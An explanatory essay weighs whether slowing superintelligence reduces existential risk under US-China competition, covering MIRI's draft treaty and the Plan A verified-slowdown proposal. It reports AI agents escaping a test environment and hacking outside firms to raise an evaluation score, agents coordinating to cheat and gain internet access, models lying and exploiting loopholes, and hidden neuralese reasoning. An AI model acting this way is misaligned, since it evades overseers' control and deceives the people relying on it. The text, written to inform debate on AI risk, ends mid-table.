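# Whether slowing the creation of superintelligence can reduce existential risk when companies in the United States and China compete to build it

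## What a slowdown would mean and who would have to slow

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet, but companies in the United States and China are making steadily more capable systems. Many people inside the American companies expect AI to take over much of the research that produces the next generation of AI. Some of them fear that people could not control a superintelligence and that humanity might not survive it. One response is to build it later, or more slowly, and spend the extra time learning how to control it. But no single developer can delay superintelligence for everyone, because its rivals would keep working. Even if every company in one country stopped, foreign companies would still be building it. The question is whether building it later helps under those conditions.

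### The terms of the debate

A superintelligence would surpass people in chemistry, law, programming, military planning and persuasion all at once, by the sort of margin a chess program has over grandmasters in chess alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that the gap could be as wide as the one between humans and frogs or fieldmice. The paper distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Opinions on timing vary widely. The paper cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, who gave even odds that AI would outperform people on nearly all tasks by 2047, and notes that estimates of the time until AGI have fallen quickly in recent years.

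Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. It also quotes the cosmologist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who denies that superintelligence is coming. These are personal judgements, since there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency.

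Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not choose, and that people can no longer stop or correct them. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a locked OpenAI test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The incident meets only part of the definition, because people could still stop the agents.

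Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its developers, or people generally, intend. If a school pays pupils for high marks, they may cheat to get the money instead of learning. Developers also train AI systems with rewards, and a system may similarly learn to get the reward without doing what its developers intended.

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute.

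Recursive self-improvement occurs when AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. An intelligence explosion would be very fast growth in capability from this loop. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the loop is starting to operate across the industry. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably visible in the work that AI coding agents now do, but they also cite critics, such as the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubt that an explosion would follow.

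American official texts now use a nearly identical term more broadly. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" (reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). The order takes its definition from an existing statute, which, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set. A program that recommends films would qualify. A White House document with "super intelligence" in its title therefore need not concern machines beyond human ability. Researchers still use the single word "superintelligence" in the older, much narrower sense.

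### The developers

A slowdown would have to bind the companies that train the most capable models. The blogger Zvi's survey of AI news for 19 November 2026, *AI #195*, listed new models from three American developers and one Chinese developer. The table adds other prominent developers in each country.

| Developer | Country | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 and sold shares to the public the same month |
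| OpenAI | United States | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026 |
| Google | United States | Released Hydrogen, a small model, and Neon, a larger one, in November 2026 |
| Meta | United States | Develops AI in a division called Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang |
| xAI | United States | Makes the Grok chatbot; now part of SpaceX |
| Alibaba | China | Makes the Qwen models; Qwen4 Max appeared in November 2026 |
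| DeepSeek | China | Known for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run |
| Moonshot AI | China | Makes the Kimi models |
| Zhipu | China | Makes the GLM models |

The leading American companies are close in AI capability. According to Zvi, GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and trails it by three points on Artificial Analysis's index. Amodei, quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, says the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

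### Who would slow

This closeness limits what one company can achieve by stopping. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the dates at which each developer would reach superintelligence if it carried on. The world gets superintelligence at the earliest of them:

T = min(T₁, T₂, T₃, …)

Suppose, for illustration, that the leading American company would build superintelligence in January 2029, a second American company in April 2029 and a Chinese company in January 2030. If the leader stops for good, superintelligence is delayed by three months. If both American companies stop for good, it is delayed by a year. The delay equals the leading company's lead over the fastest developer still working. A lead here is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability.

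The formula assumes that the remaining developers keep their old pace. If the leader halted, they could slow down too, because followers learn from leaders. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A halt could also speed the followers up, if the customers, investors and engineers of the company that stopped moved to them.

Proposals differ in how many of these dates they would move. The narrowest is a slowdown by one company. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, and Anthropic later delayed the start of training for a new model by at least six weeks. A broader proposal is to slow one country's whole industry, through legislation or an agreement among the companies. In his September essay, Amodei calls for this kind of coordination among companies in democratic countries, and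 says some forms of it are legally difficult without government support. Competition law is one obstacle because it restricts what rival companies may agree to.

A joint slowdown by the United States and China would cover all the developers in the table. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* collects reactions that include the argument that a scheme would need only these two countries at the start, because others would follow them. A worldwide slowdown would also bind developers in third countries, who matter more the longer the limits last because they have more time to catch up.

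A slowdown is unilateral when one company or country slows while its rivals continue. Whether a slowdown counts as unilateral therefore depends on which rivals are being considered. A federal law that held back every American developer equally would let Anthropic slow without losing ground to OpenAI, but it would still be a unilateral slowdown by the United States relative to China. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party would accept restraint by all but fears being the only one to hold back. Governments can face the same dilemma with each other.

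### What the limit would apply to

Slowing development also requires choosing what to delay, and the simplest choice is the start of a training run. Anthropic's six-week delay is an example. A company can adopt such a delay overnight, but its researchers may keep improving their methods and it may keep adding chips to its data centres. This creates an overhang, a stock of unused chips or methods that allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. A late start therefore delays the next model but may delay later ones by less.

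A limit on compute would forbid training runs above a set number of FLOP. It is attractive largely because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. But better algorithms get more capability from the same compute, so a fixed cap would slow progress without stopping it. If, for illustration, the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a run at the cap three years from now would match a run eight times as large today. Whoever sets the cap would have to lower it periodically to hold capability constant.

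Other proposals target recursive self-improvement directly by restricting the use of AI in AI research. The Business Times reports that Amodei has asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help train its successors. If a developer needs four months for each generation and can start on the next only with the new model's help, a 90-day wait would stretch its cycle to about seven months. The wait would add less time if the previous model could do most of the work in the meantime. Someone would also need access inside the company to know which model was doing which work.

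Capability itself can be the object. In a post of 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and the president of OpenAI, proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, with proof of sufficient safeguards before developers pass each threshold. Their preferred yardstick is perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N words that actually come next, then

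perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as unsure as a person choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a compute cap because it would also detect gains from better methods, if the measurement is sound. Sound measurement is difficult because scores are comparable only when developers use the same test text and count words in the same way, and skill at predicting text is an indirect sign of what a model can do when it acts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach.

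The strictest option is a moratorium, an agreed or legislated halt to building superintelligence or to training beyond a set limit. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, the bill would prohibit the development and deployment of superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until federal safety regulations are in place. The pause would also cover some weaker systems. The prohibition alone would not affect them, provided that regulators can tell in advance which training runs might produce superintelligence.

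Most company heads who favour slowing reject a moratorium and speak of "pacing". Amodei uses the word to mean continuing to train models, but slowly enough to align and safeguard each one and have outsiders confirm the work. Martin traces the preference to a fatalistic belief in the industry that somebody will sooner or later build whatever can be built. On that view, an indefinite pause is impractical, and the realistic aim is to slow development enough to get safeguards ready first. Whether that belief is correct depends partly on what governments do, so it alone cannot settle whether a pause is practical.

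### Calls to slow, 2023 to 2026

The first widely known call for a slowdown came in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 22 October 2025 the institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until certain conditions on safety and public support are met. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. The letter asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI research if needed. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. On 30 November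 he published an outline for legislation, and a few hours later Altman and Brockman published their proposal for capability limits.

Over these three and a half years, calls for a slowdown spread from outside critics to the people who run the companies, but their supporters want different things. Supporters of the 2025 Statement want nobody to build superintelligence until its conditions are met. Amodei wants to keep building, at a pace that safety work can match. Some opponents accept that two more years of alignment research would make everyone safer, but still oppose a slowdown because they expect a rival to spend those years catching up. Others doubt that more time would bring safety under any arrangement, so their objection doesn't depend on what China does. These positions differ on whether delay would lower existential risk if every developer took part, and on what would happen to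 that risk if only some did.

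## The case for stopping until superintelligence can be built safely

The firmest advocates of a halt expect that a superintelligence built with present methods would escape control, whoever built it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, go further, arguing in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that building superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding would lead to human extinction.

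MIRI's Technical Governance Team has drafted a treaty to prevent that. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from a weaker premise than the book's. They think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt. They point out that governments already impose strict rules on nuclear plants to avoid accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

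### From unsolved alignment to a halt

The argument begins with how developers make AI systems. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well, and nobody can write a chosen goal into those numbers by hand. Scher and colleagues see the faults of existing models as evidence that training does not reliably produce the goals developers want. Models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users, and users can still word requests to get answers the developer tried to prevent.

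*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of OpenAI agents that coordinated in the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks and gain internet access. Such cases are good evidence that developers cannot yet make their models behave as intended, but predicting how a far more capable system would behave still requires extrapolating from them.

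When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers make the next design safer. After a failure with superintelligence, people might get no second attempt, because the system could stop them from making one. Developers can test weaker systems first, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake. A system that would seize power if it could may pass every test while it is too weak to try.

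Scher and colleagues doubt that AI systems can do the alignment research themselves, as some companies hope. Early systems may be too weak to solve alignment, and systems strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. Researchers would also be relying on systems that might themselves be misaligned.

A misaligned superintelligence would endanger people outside the country that built it, so Americans would be no safer from a system that escaped in California than from one that escaped in Beijing. It might kill people to prevent them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, a reply to an essay urging the United States to beat China, Brakel (2024) concludes that an arms race makes sense only if somebody can win it.

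This last step depends heavily on how likely failure is. Suppose, for illustration, that an American superintelligence would have a 95 percent chance of killing everyone and a Chinese one a 98 percent chance. Winning the race would lower the risk by three percentage points, while a lasting halt would remove all 98. If the chances were 10 and 13 percent instead, winning would still lower the risk by three points, but a halt would remove only 13. A government may also care a great deal about who holds power in the roughly nine cases out of ten where humanity survives. Somebody who accepts the lower numbers could therefore prefer to race. Scher and colleagues reject that choice because they think no government should accept a 10 percent chance of extinction, whatever it might gain.

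Some campaigners reject a mere slowdown for the same reason. Andrea Miotti, whose nonprofit ControlAI lobbies for a ban in the United States, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That is too strong if researchers could solve alignment in the time a slowdown gained. His objection is stronger against a slowdown of fixed length, which might end before they had finished.

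### The Statement on Superintelligence

The October 2025 Statement calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence that would last at least until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Meeting both conditions would not necessarily end the prohibition.

The Future of Life Institute counted almost 65,000 signatures by the end of that month. Signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. Signers did not have to share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of extinction.

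One objection is that nobody may ever prove superintelligence safe, which would make a conditional ban permanent in practice. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), replies that the Statement is not a ban in the usual sense and only requires adequate safety measures for a technology that could cause extinction. Consensus also requires less than proof, as when scientists agree that certain vaccines are safe without having proved it.

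But they reached that agreement through trials in which failure was survivable. If a failed superintelligence leaves no second chance, nobody can run such a trial, and any consensus would have to rest on theory and tests of weaker systems. Scher and colleagues suggest more concrete conditions, including an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and a single development project under global monitoring. They leave the details to governments. A supporter of the halt can also accept the objection and argue that superintelligence should not be built unless someone can show it to be safe.

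The evidence on public opinion comes mainly from a poll that the institute released with the Statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. In it, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI unless people first confirm that they can control it and make it safe, including 30 percent who thought that nobody should ever develop it. On a separate question, 64 percent also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Only 5 percent wanted development as quickly as possible, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

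Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took this last figure to mean that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race, but the poll does not support so large a number. Sixteen percent wanted superhuman AI developed either at full speed or through normal business processes, another 16 percent had no clear position, and 59 percent called competition with other countries a good reason to build it. The poll therefore shows majority support for caution, but not necessarily for stopping while China continues. The pollsters also gave respondents a description beforehand in which critics warned of "extreme risks" and proponents promised "enormous benefits", and either phrase may have influenced the answers.

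### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want a halt in every country, partly because they estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months. Their draft agreement has fifteen articles, and its numbers are first guesses that negotiators would revise. Some company heads say they would join a general halt. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed, according to *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* by the British peer Lord Hunt.

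Under Article I, each member promises not to develop superintelligence or permit work that materially advances towards it. The promise covers earlier steps because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Article II defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It also treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so members would not have to prove what a developer intended.

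Article III gives control to an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues give the two countries this position because no agreement could work without them. The council acts by consensus and can admit other countries. A technical body under the council, with a director-general, runs the inspections and maintains the rules. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

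Article IV limits training:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the technical body makes an exception, for example for self-driving cars or medicine |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

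The upper limit is below the amount of computation leading developers were already using to train models. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and a higher limit could allow a run that produces a dangerous model. They also wanted a margin for algorithmic progress. They cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships and required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large ships.

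Companies could keep running the models they already had. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in 2025, they thought it was not obvious that running existing models would speed up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that models able to automate AI research would require controls on use as well as on training, and that these controls would be more invasive. If Amodei is right that AI systems have begun to improve their successors, an agreement signed now would probably need controls on use from the start.

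### Chips and research

A training limit is of little use if developers can train on hidden chips. Article V therefore gives each member 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities. The cut-off is the computing power of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The number follows from the training limits:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of capacity used)

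An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. At half capacity, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but two years to reach 10²⁴, so small groups of chips could go unmonitored without posing much danger, at least with the methods of 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Article VI extends the tracking to newly made chips, sets a presumption against sales to non-members and lets the council cap yearly production. Article VII provides for inspectors, cameras and other means of checking what the chips are doing.

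Article VIII restricts research because algorithmic progress could eventually bring dangerous training within reach of ordinary home computers. It covers research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. Members would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work. Article IX requires each country to create or empower an agency that penalises violations. Foreign officials could interview researchers, and the coalition could track where those researchers work.

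In the United States, these rules would raise a constitutional free speech problem. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They compare their proposal with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. It might have done so in 1979, but the government dropped its case to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The comparison is imperfect because knowledge of machine learning is already spread across private companies and universities. Scher and colleagues make a reasonable case that a halt needs research limits, but American courts might still strike them down.

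Another objection is that people would lose benefits from AI. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion as a reply to an earlier article by Miotti, argues that holding back AI could deprive humanity of tools against other existential threats, such as a universal vaccine against new viruses. Article VIII partly addresses this by allowing AI research for specific purposes, including drug discovery and climate modelling. Scher and colleagues admit that the world would still lose some benefits of more capable general systems.

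Tracking researchers and computers could also help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but think the present course is worse, since it could leave one to ten people at a private company in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That comparison depends on the builders keeping control of the technology, which MIRI's researchers otherwise doubt.

### Enforcement and change

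Articles X and XI deal with suspected cheating. Members share intelligence, protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and may ask for an inspection of a suspicious site. The council must approve each inspection by consensus. As long as the United States and China are the council's only members, either could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Each would have to rely on its own spies and satellites to watch the other.

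Countries outside the agreement would face export bans on AI chips, and possibly force if they worked towards superintelligence. Article XII provides for sanctions, visa bans and appeals to the United Nations Security Council before force is used, except in emergencies. A member could then sabotage AI projects with cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb data centres. It would have to explain its aims publicly and stop once the danger had passed, and it could not use the attack to annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review each attack, but the attacker would not need its permission.

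Such threats could plausibly deter a small country, but making them against China or the United States would risk nuclear war. The agreement between those two therefore depends mostly on each side believing that superintelligence would kill its own people too.

The limits can change as the technology does. Under Article XIII, the technical body tests newly trained models to see whether the thresholds still make sense. The director-general can tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Article XIV lets the council amend the agreement by consensus and requires a review conference every three years. Either Washington or Beijing could therefore stop the other from loosening the limits or permanently tightening them.

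### How a halt might end

Critics also expect any pause to collapse and the race to resume. Some precedents support this view. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to give up intermediate-range missiles indefinitely, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

Article XV is meant to deter countries from leaving the agreement. A departing country must give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, and it remains open to attack if it then pursues superintelligence. It is hard to see who could force either superpower to comply. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures negotiators could add, such as switches that would let each side permanently shut off the other's chips.

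The research limits and the cap on chip production would reduce the overhang that builds up during a halt but not eliminate it, because the chips running existing models could return to training on the day the agreement failed. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might add a decade or more to any later attempt, but Scher and colleagues decided against that because people would lose the use of today's AI. A halt that collapsed could still have been worthwhile if alignment research had advanced further during it than the ability to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and they want an agreement that could last for decades.

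Yudkowsky and Soares have proposed using that much time to make people more intelligent, so that more capable researchers could work on alignment. A more modest version would improve human judgement, for instance through better forecasting and better ways for governments to weigh expert advice. Either might address the worry that scientists will never agree on how to build superintelligence safely, since the people working on the problem would be better at it. Enhancement is speculative, however, and genetic enhancement would be slow, because the children would need about twenty-five years to become researchers. The halt would then have to last through roughly six American presidential terms.

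## The case for a verified slowdown by the United States and China

Some researchers who want to slow AI down doubt that a halt could last for decades. They would rather slow development for ten or more years before superintelligence arrives, under a deal that lets the United States and China check each other's compliance. The most detailed plan for this is *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, from the nonprofit AI Futures Project. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *Plan A* is a year-by-year story in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, with supplements on how each part would work.

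The plan is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to a long interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Kokotajlo also said that even if governments carried out the plan, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent. He supports it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

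### How the plan would work

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the United States makes a deal with China in 2029. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the authors think China would accept because its leaders share some of the American fears and, since they are behind, would benefit from an enforced tie.

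Each country first declares where its AI chips are. All new training then stops worldwide while the governments negotiate, according to *Executive summary*, a reader's outline of the plan. Companies can keep running the models they already have.

Training resumes in data centres that both countries monitor. The existing companies still do the work, but the two governments cap how capable the systems can be and raise the cap at the same time and rate. Most of the improvement comes from adding chips rather than from better algorithms, because inspectors can guard a data centre, but a hidden project could copy an algorithm.

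More chips would also let developers choose safer methods that use more computing power. Many current models write out their reasoning in words, which people can check for signs of deception. A model might reason more efficiently in internal numbers that nobody can read, which researchers call neuralese. The two countries could ban neuralese and use extra chips to make up for the lost efficiency. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls this kind of loss a safety tax and argues that companies can accept it only if their rivals have to accept it too.

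Companies would also have to publish how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters. Customers' conversations and the models' weights would stay private. Outsiders could then check a company's safety claims and see what values it was training into its AIs. Other companies and countries would catch up with the leaders, which the plan's supporters want because they fear that a few executives or one president could otherwise control all the most capable AI.

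Under Plan A, the two governments stop raising the ceiling on AI capabilities in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. The writer Maxwell Tabarrok, quoted in Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model of 2026, safe. Larsen replies that the plan avoids this problem by scaling quickly to expert-level AI before pausing.

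During the pause, researchers would put these AIs to work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks a decade would probably be too short for people working without AI. But a billion aligned AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, could plausibly solve the problem in a few years.

Those AIs might themselves be misaligned, so the plan's first safeguard is containment. Alexander describes data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, where AIs from rival companies monitor one another and report anything suspicious to people. A contained AI could still hand over alignment research with a hidden flaw, so the early work would aim to make the AIs trustworthy enough for people to rely on their results.

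Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while human governments still control policy. Superintelligence follows soon after. If alignment remains unsolved, the pause can continue indefinitely.

Life during this slowdown would still change very quickly. In the scenario, the economy is growing about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and by 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, though everyone receives a share of the proceeds. Zvi thinks that these forecasts are too optimistic but that the case for the plan would still hold if growth were much slower.

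### Why not a long halt

The authors call a long halt Plan S, for "shut it all down". They take it seriously, and one of them told readers in an online discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project that it might even be better than Plan A. Their main reason for not recommending it is that they expect it to collapse. One author estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance that a deal was still working after t years would be

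P(t) = 0.5^(t/10)

That gives the deal a 50 percent chance of lasting ten years and about an 18 percent chance of lasting twenty-five, the time that genetically enhanced children would need to become researchers. The estimate is a personal judgement, and the risk of collapse might well fall as both sides got used to the deal. But Alexander's precedents are discouraging. Russia and the United States kept limits on nuclear weapons for decades, but the last treaty lapsed in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

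He gives two further reasons to finish within a decade or two. The authors estimate that inspectors would miss about 1.5 percent of existing chips, and a hidden project using them might reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than ten years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a university's computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous AI.

How people use a limited slowdown matters more than how long it lasts. *Five counterintuitive insights* estimates a 95 percent chance of a great future if Plan A is executed well for ten years, 50 percent if a ten-year slowdown simply caps computing power with no exception for safety research, and 20 percent with no slowdown. The 95 percent figure overstates what a government could expect when it signed, because it assumes the plan goes well for ten years, and the authors give any deal only about even odds of lasting that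 long in good condition.

Nate Soares, a supporter of a halt whom Zvi quotes, expects that people working with AIs would settle on wrong answers about alignment and then proceed anyway. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S. Supporters of the two plans disagree partly about whether researchers would recognise failure in time. If they would, a decade with expert-level AIs is worth far more than a decade without them, but if not, those AIs bring the world closer to disaster.

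### Data centres within the rival's reach

Adding chips for ten years creates a large overhang. If the deal collapsed, both countries could race with far more computing power than they had when they signed it. *Five counterintuitive insights* concedes that this could easily be worse than never having slowed down.

One proposal is for each country to build its new data centres where the other can reach them. The United States would build in Mongolia, on China's border, and China would build in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless the other kept sending them encrypted messages. If China caught the United States cheating, it could cut off the messages and destroy the American data centres. It could not easily seize them, because the Americans would wreck the chips as they left.

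Each country also keeps a smaller stock of chips in storage, in roughly the proportions that held before the deal. A government that broke the deal in 2035 would therefore lose what it had built since signing and return to about where it started. It would gain little by cheating if its rival carried out the threat. The arrangement is called mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

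Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that the threat would work. His essay *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* begins with the cost of failure. In the scenario the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The authors estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so if computing power has grown by a factor of k,

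speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ k)

A hundredfold increase makes an intelligence explosion 25 times faster, and a ten-thousandfold increase makes it 625 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

These times are probably underestimates. A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that if researchers must wait a week for one experiment's result before designing the next, extra chips do not shorten the wait. But even a much smaller speed-up could leave too little time to respond. Davidson notes that a few days' delay in detecting the cheating or destroying the data centres might be fatal, and that the cheating country could copy its models elsewhere first.

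Davidson worries most that a government would decide not to carry out its threat to destroy a cheating country's data centres. If the United States cheated, China would hesitate to attack because the United States would then destroy China's data centres, just as fear of retaliation deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. Factories and robots would have to be destroyed too, or the cheating country could quickly rebuild, so China would be choosing to wreck most of the physical economy on both sides. Davidson suggests programming AI systems to bomb the data centres without human approval. That might make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world's wealth.

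The blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* and its author's later comments add that the warning signs would be unclear. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the only sign of a dangerous step in AI research might be a disputed expert judgement. A government could also use the threat for unrelated reasons. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, destroying everyone's chips would favour China.

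The paper argues that placing the data centres farther from the rival's border would make matters worse, because the owner might be able to hold them by force or the two countries might fight over them. With the data centres next to the border, the owner would probably destroy its own chips and nobody would drop a bomb. This is a fair answer to the worry about speed, but it does little to show that a president would choose to start the destruction.

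Davidson's alternative is to freeze the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. Far fewer chips would then be available to fuel a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Governments could add chips later, but would find it very hard to give up chips that their economies already used. The drawbacks are that algorithms leak to hidden projects, and that smaller models may need to reason in neuralese, which humans can't readily read, to reach the same capability. Davidson leans towards starting this way but is unsure which method is safer.

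The choice depends partly on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion is 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it faster adds little risk. If the danger is closer to 10 percent, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, then building the chips could cause the disaster the plan is meant to prevent.

Davidson also expects the plan to strengthen China, which would nearly match the United States in computing power and have access to all the published algorithms. Even if both sides destroyed their data centres, China would keep its knowledge of the algorithms. He still believes the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

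### The dispute over open research

Publishing all AI research could also spread a dangerous discovery. In the AI Futures Project's discussion, one critic argued that somebody might find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Monitoring large data centres would then do little good. The critic proposed making it a crime to share such research, limiting advanced work to vetted people, and placing American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would also restrict dangerous AI research.

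The plan's proponents answer that it would slow the search for better algorithms in other ways. Regulators could forbid companies to use risky methods, and companies would have less reason to look for new methods if rivals could copy them at once. The critic replied that many advances came from people who gave their ideas away, such as the Google researchers who published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That weakens the argument from incentives, but keeping algorithms secret could make cheating easier. If only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, either could run it on a few hidden chips without the other noticing.

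*Five counterintuitive insights* gives rough estimates of the trade-off for three levels of openness:

| Rule for research | Progress that hidden projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the public |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish nearly all code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
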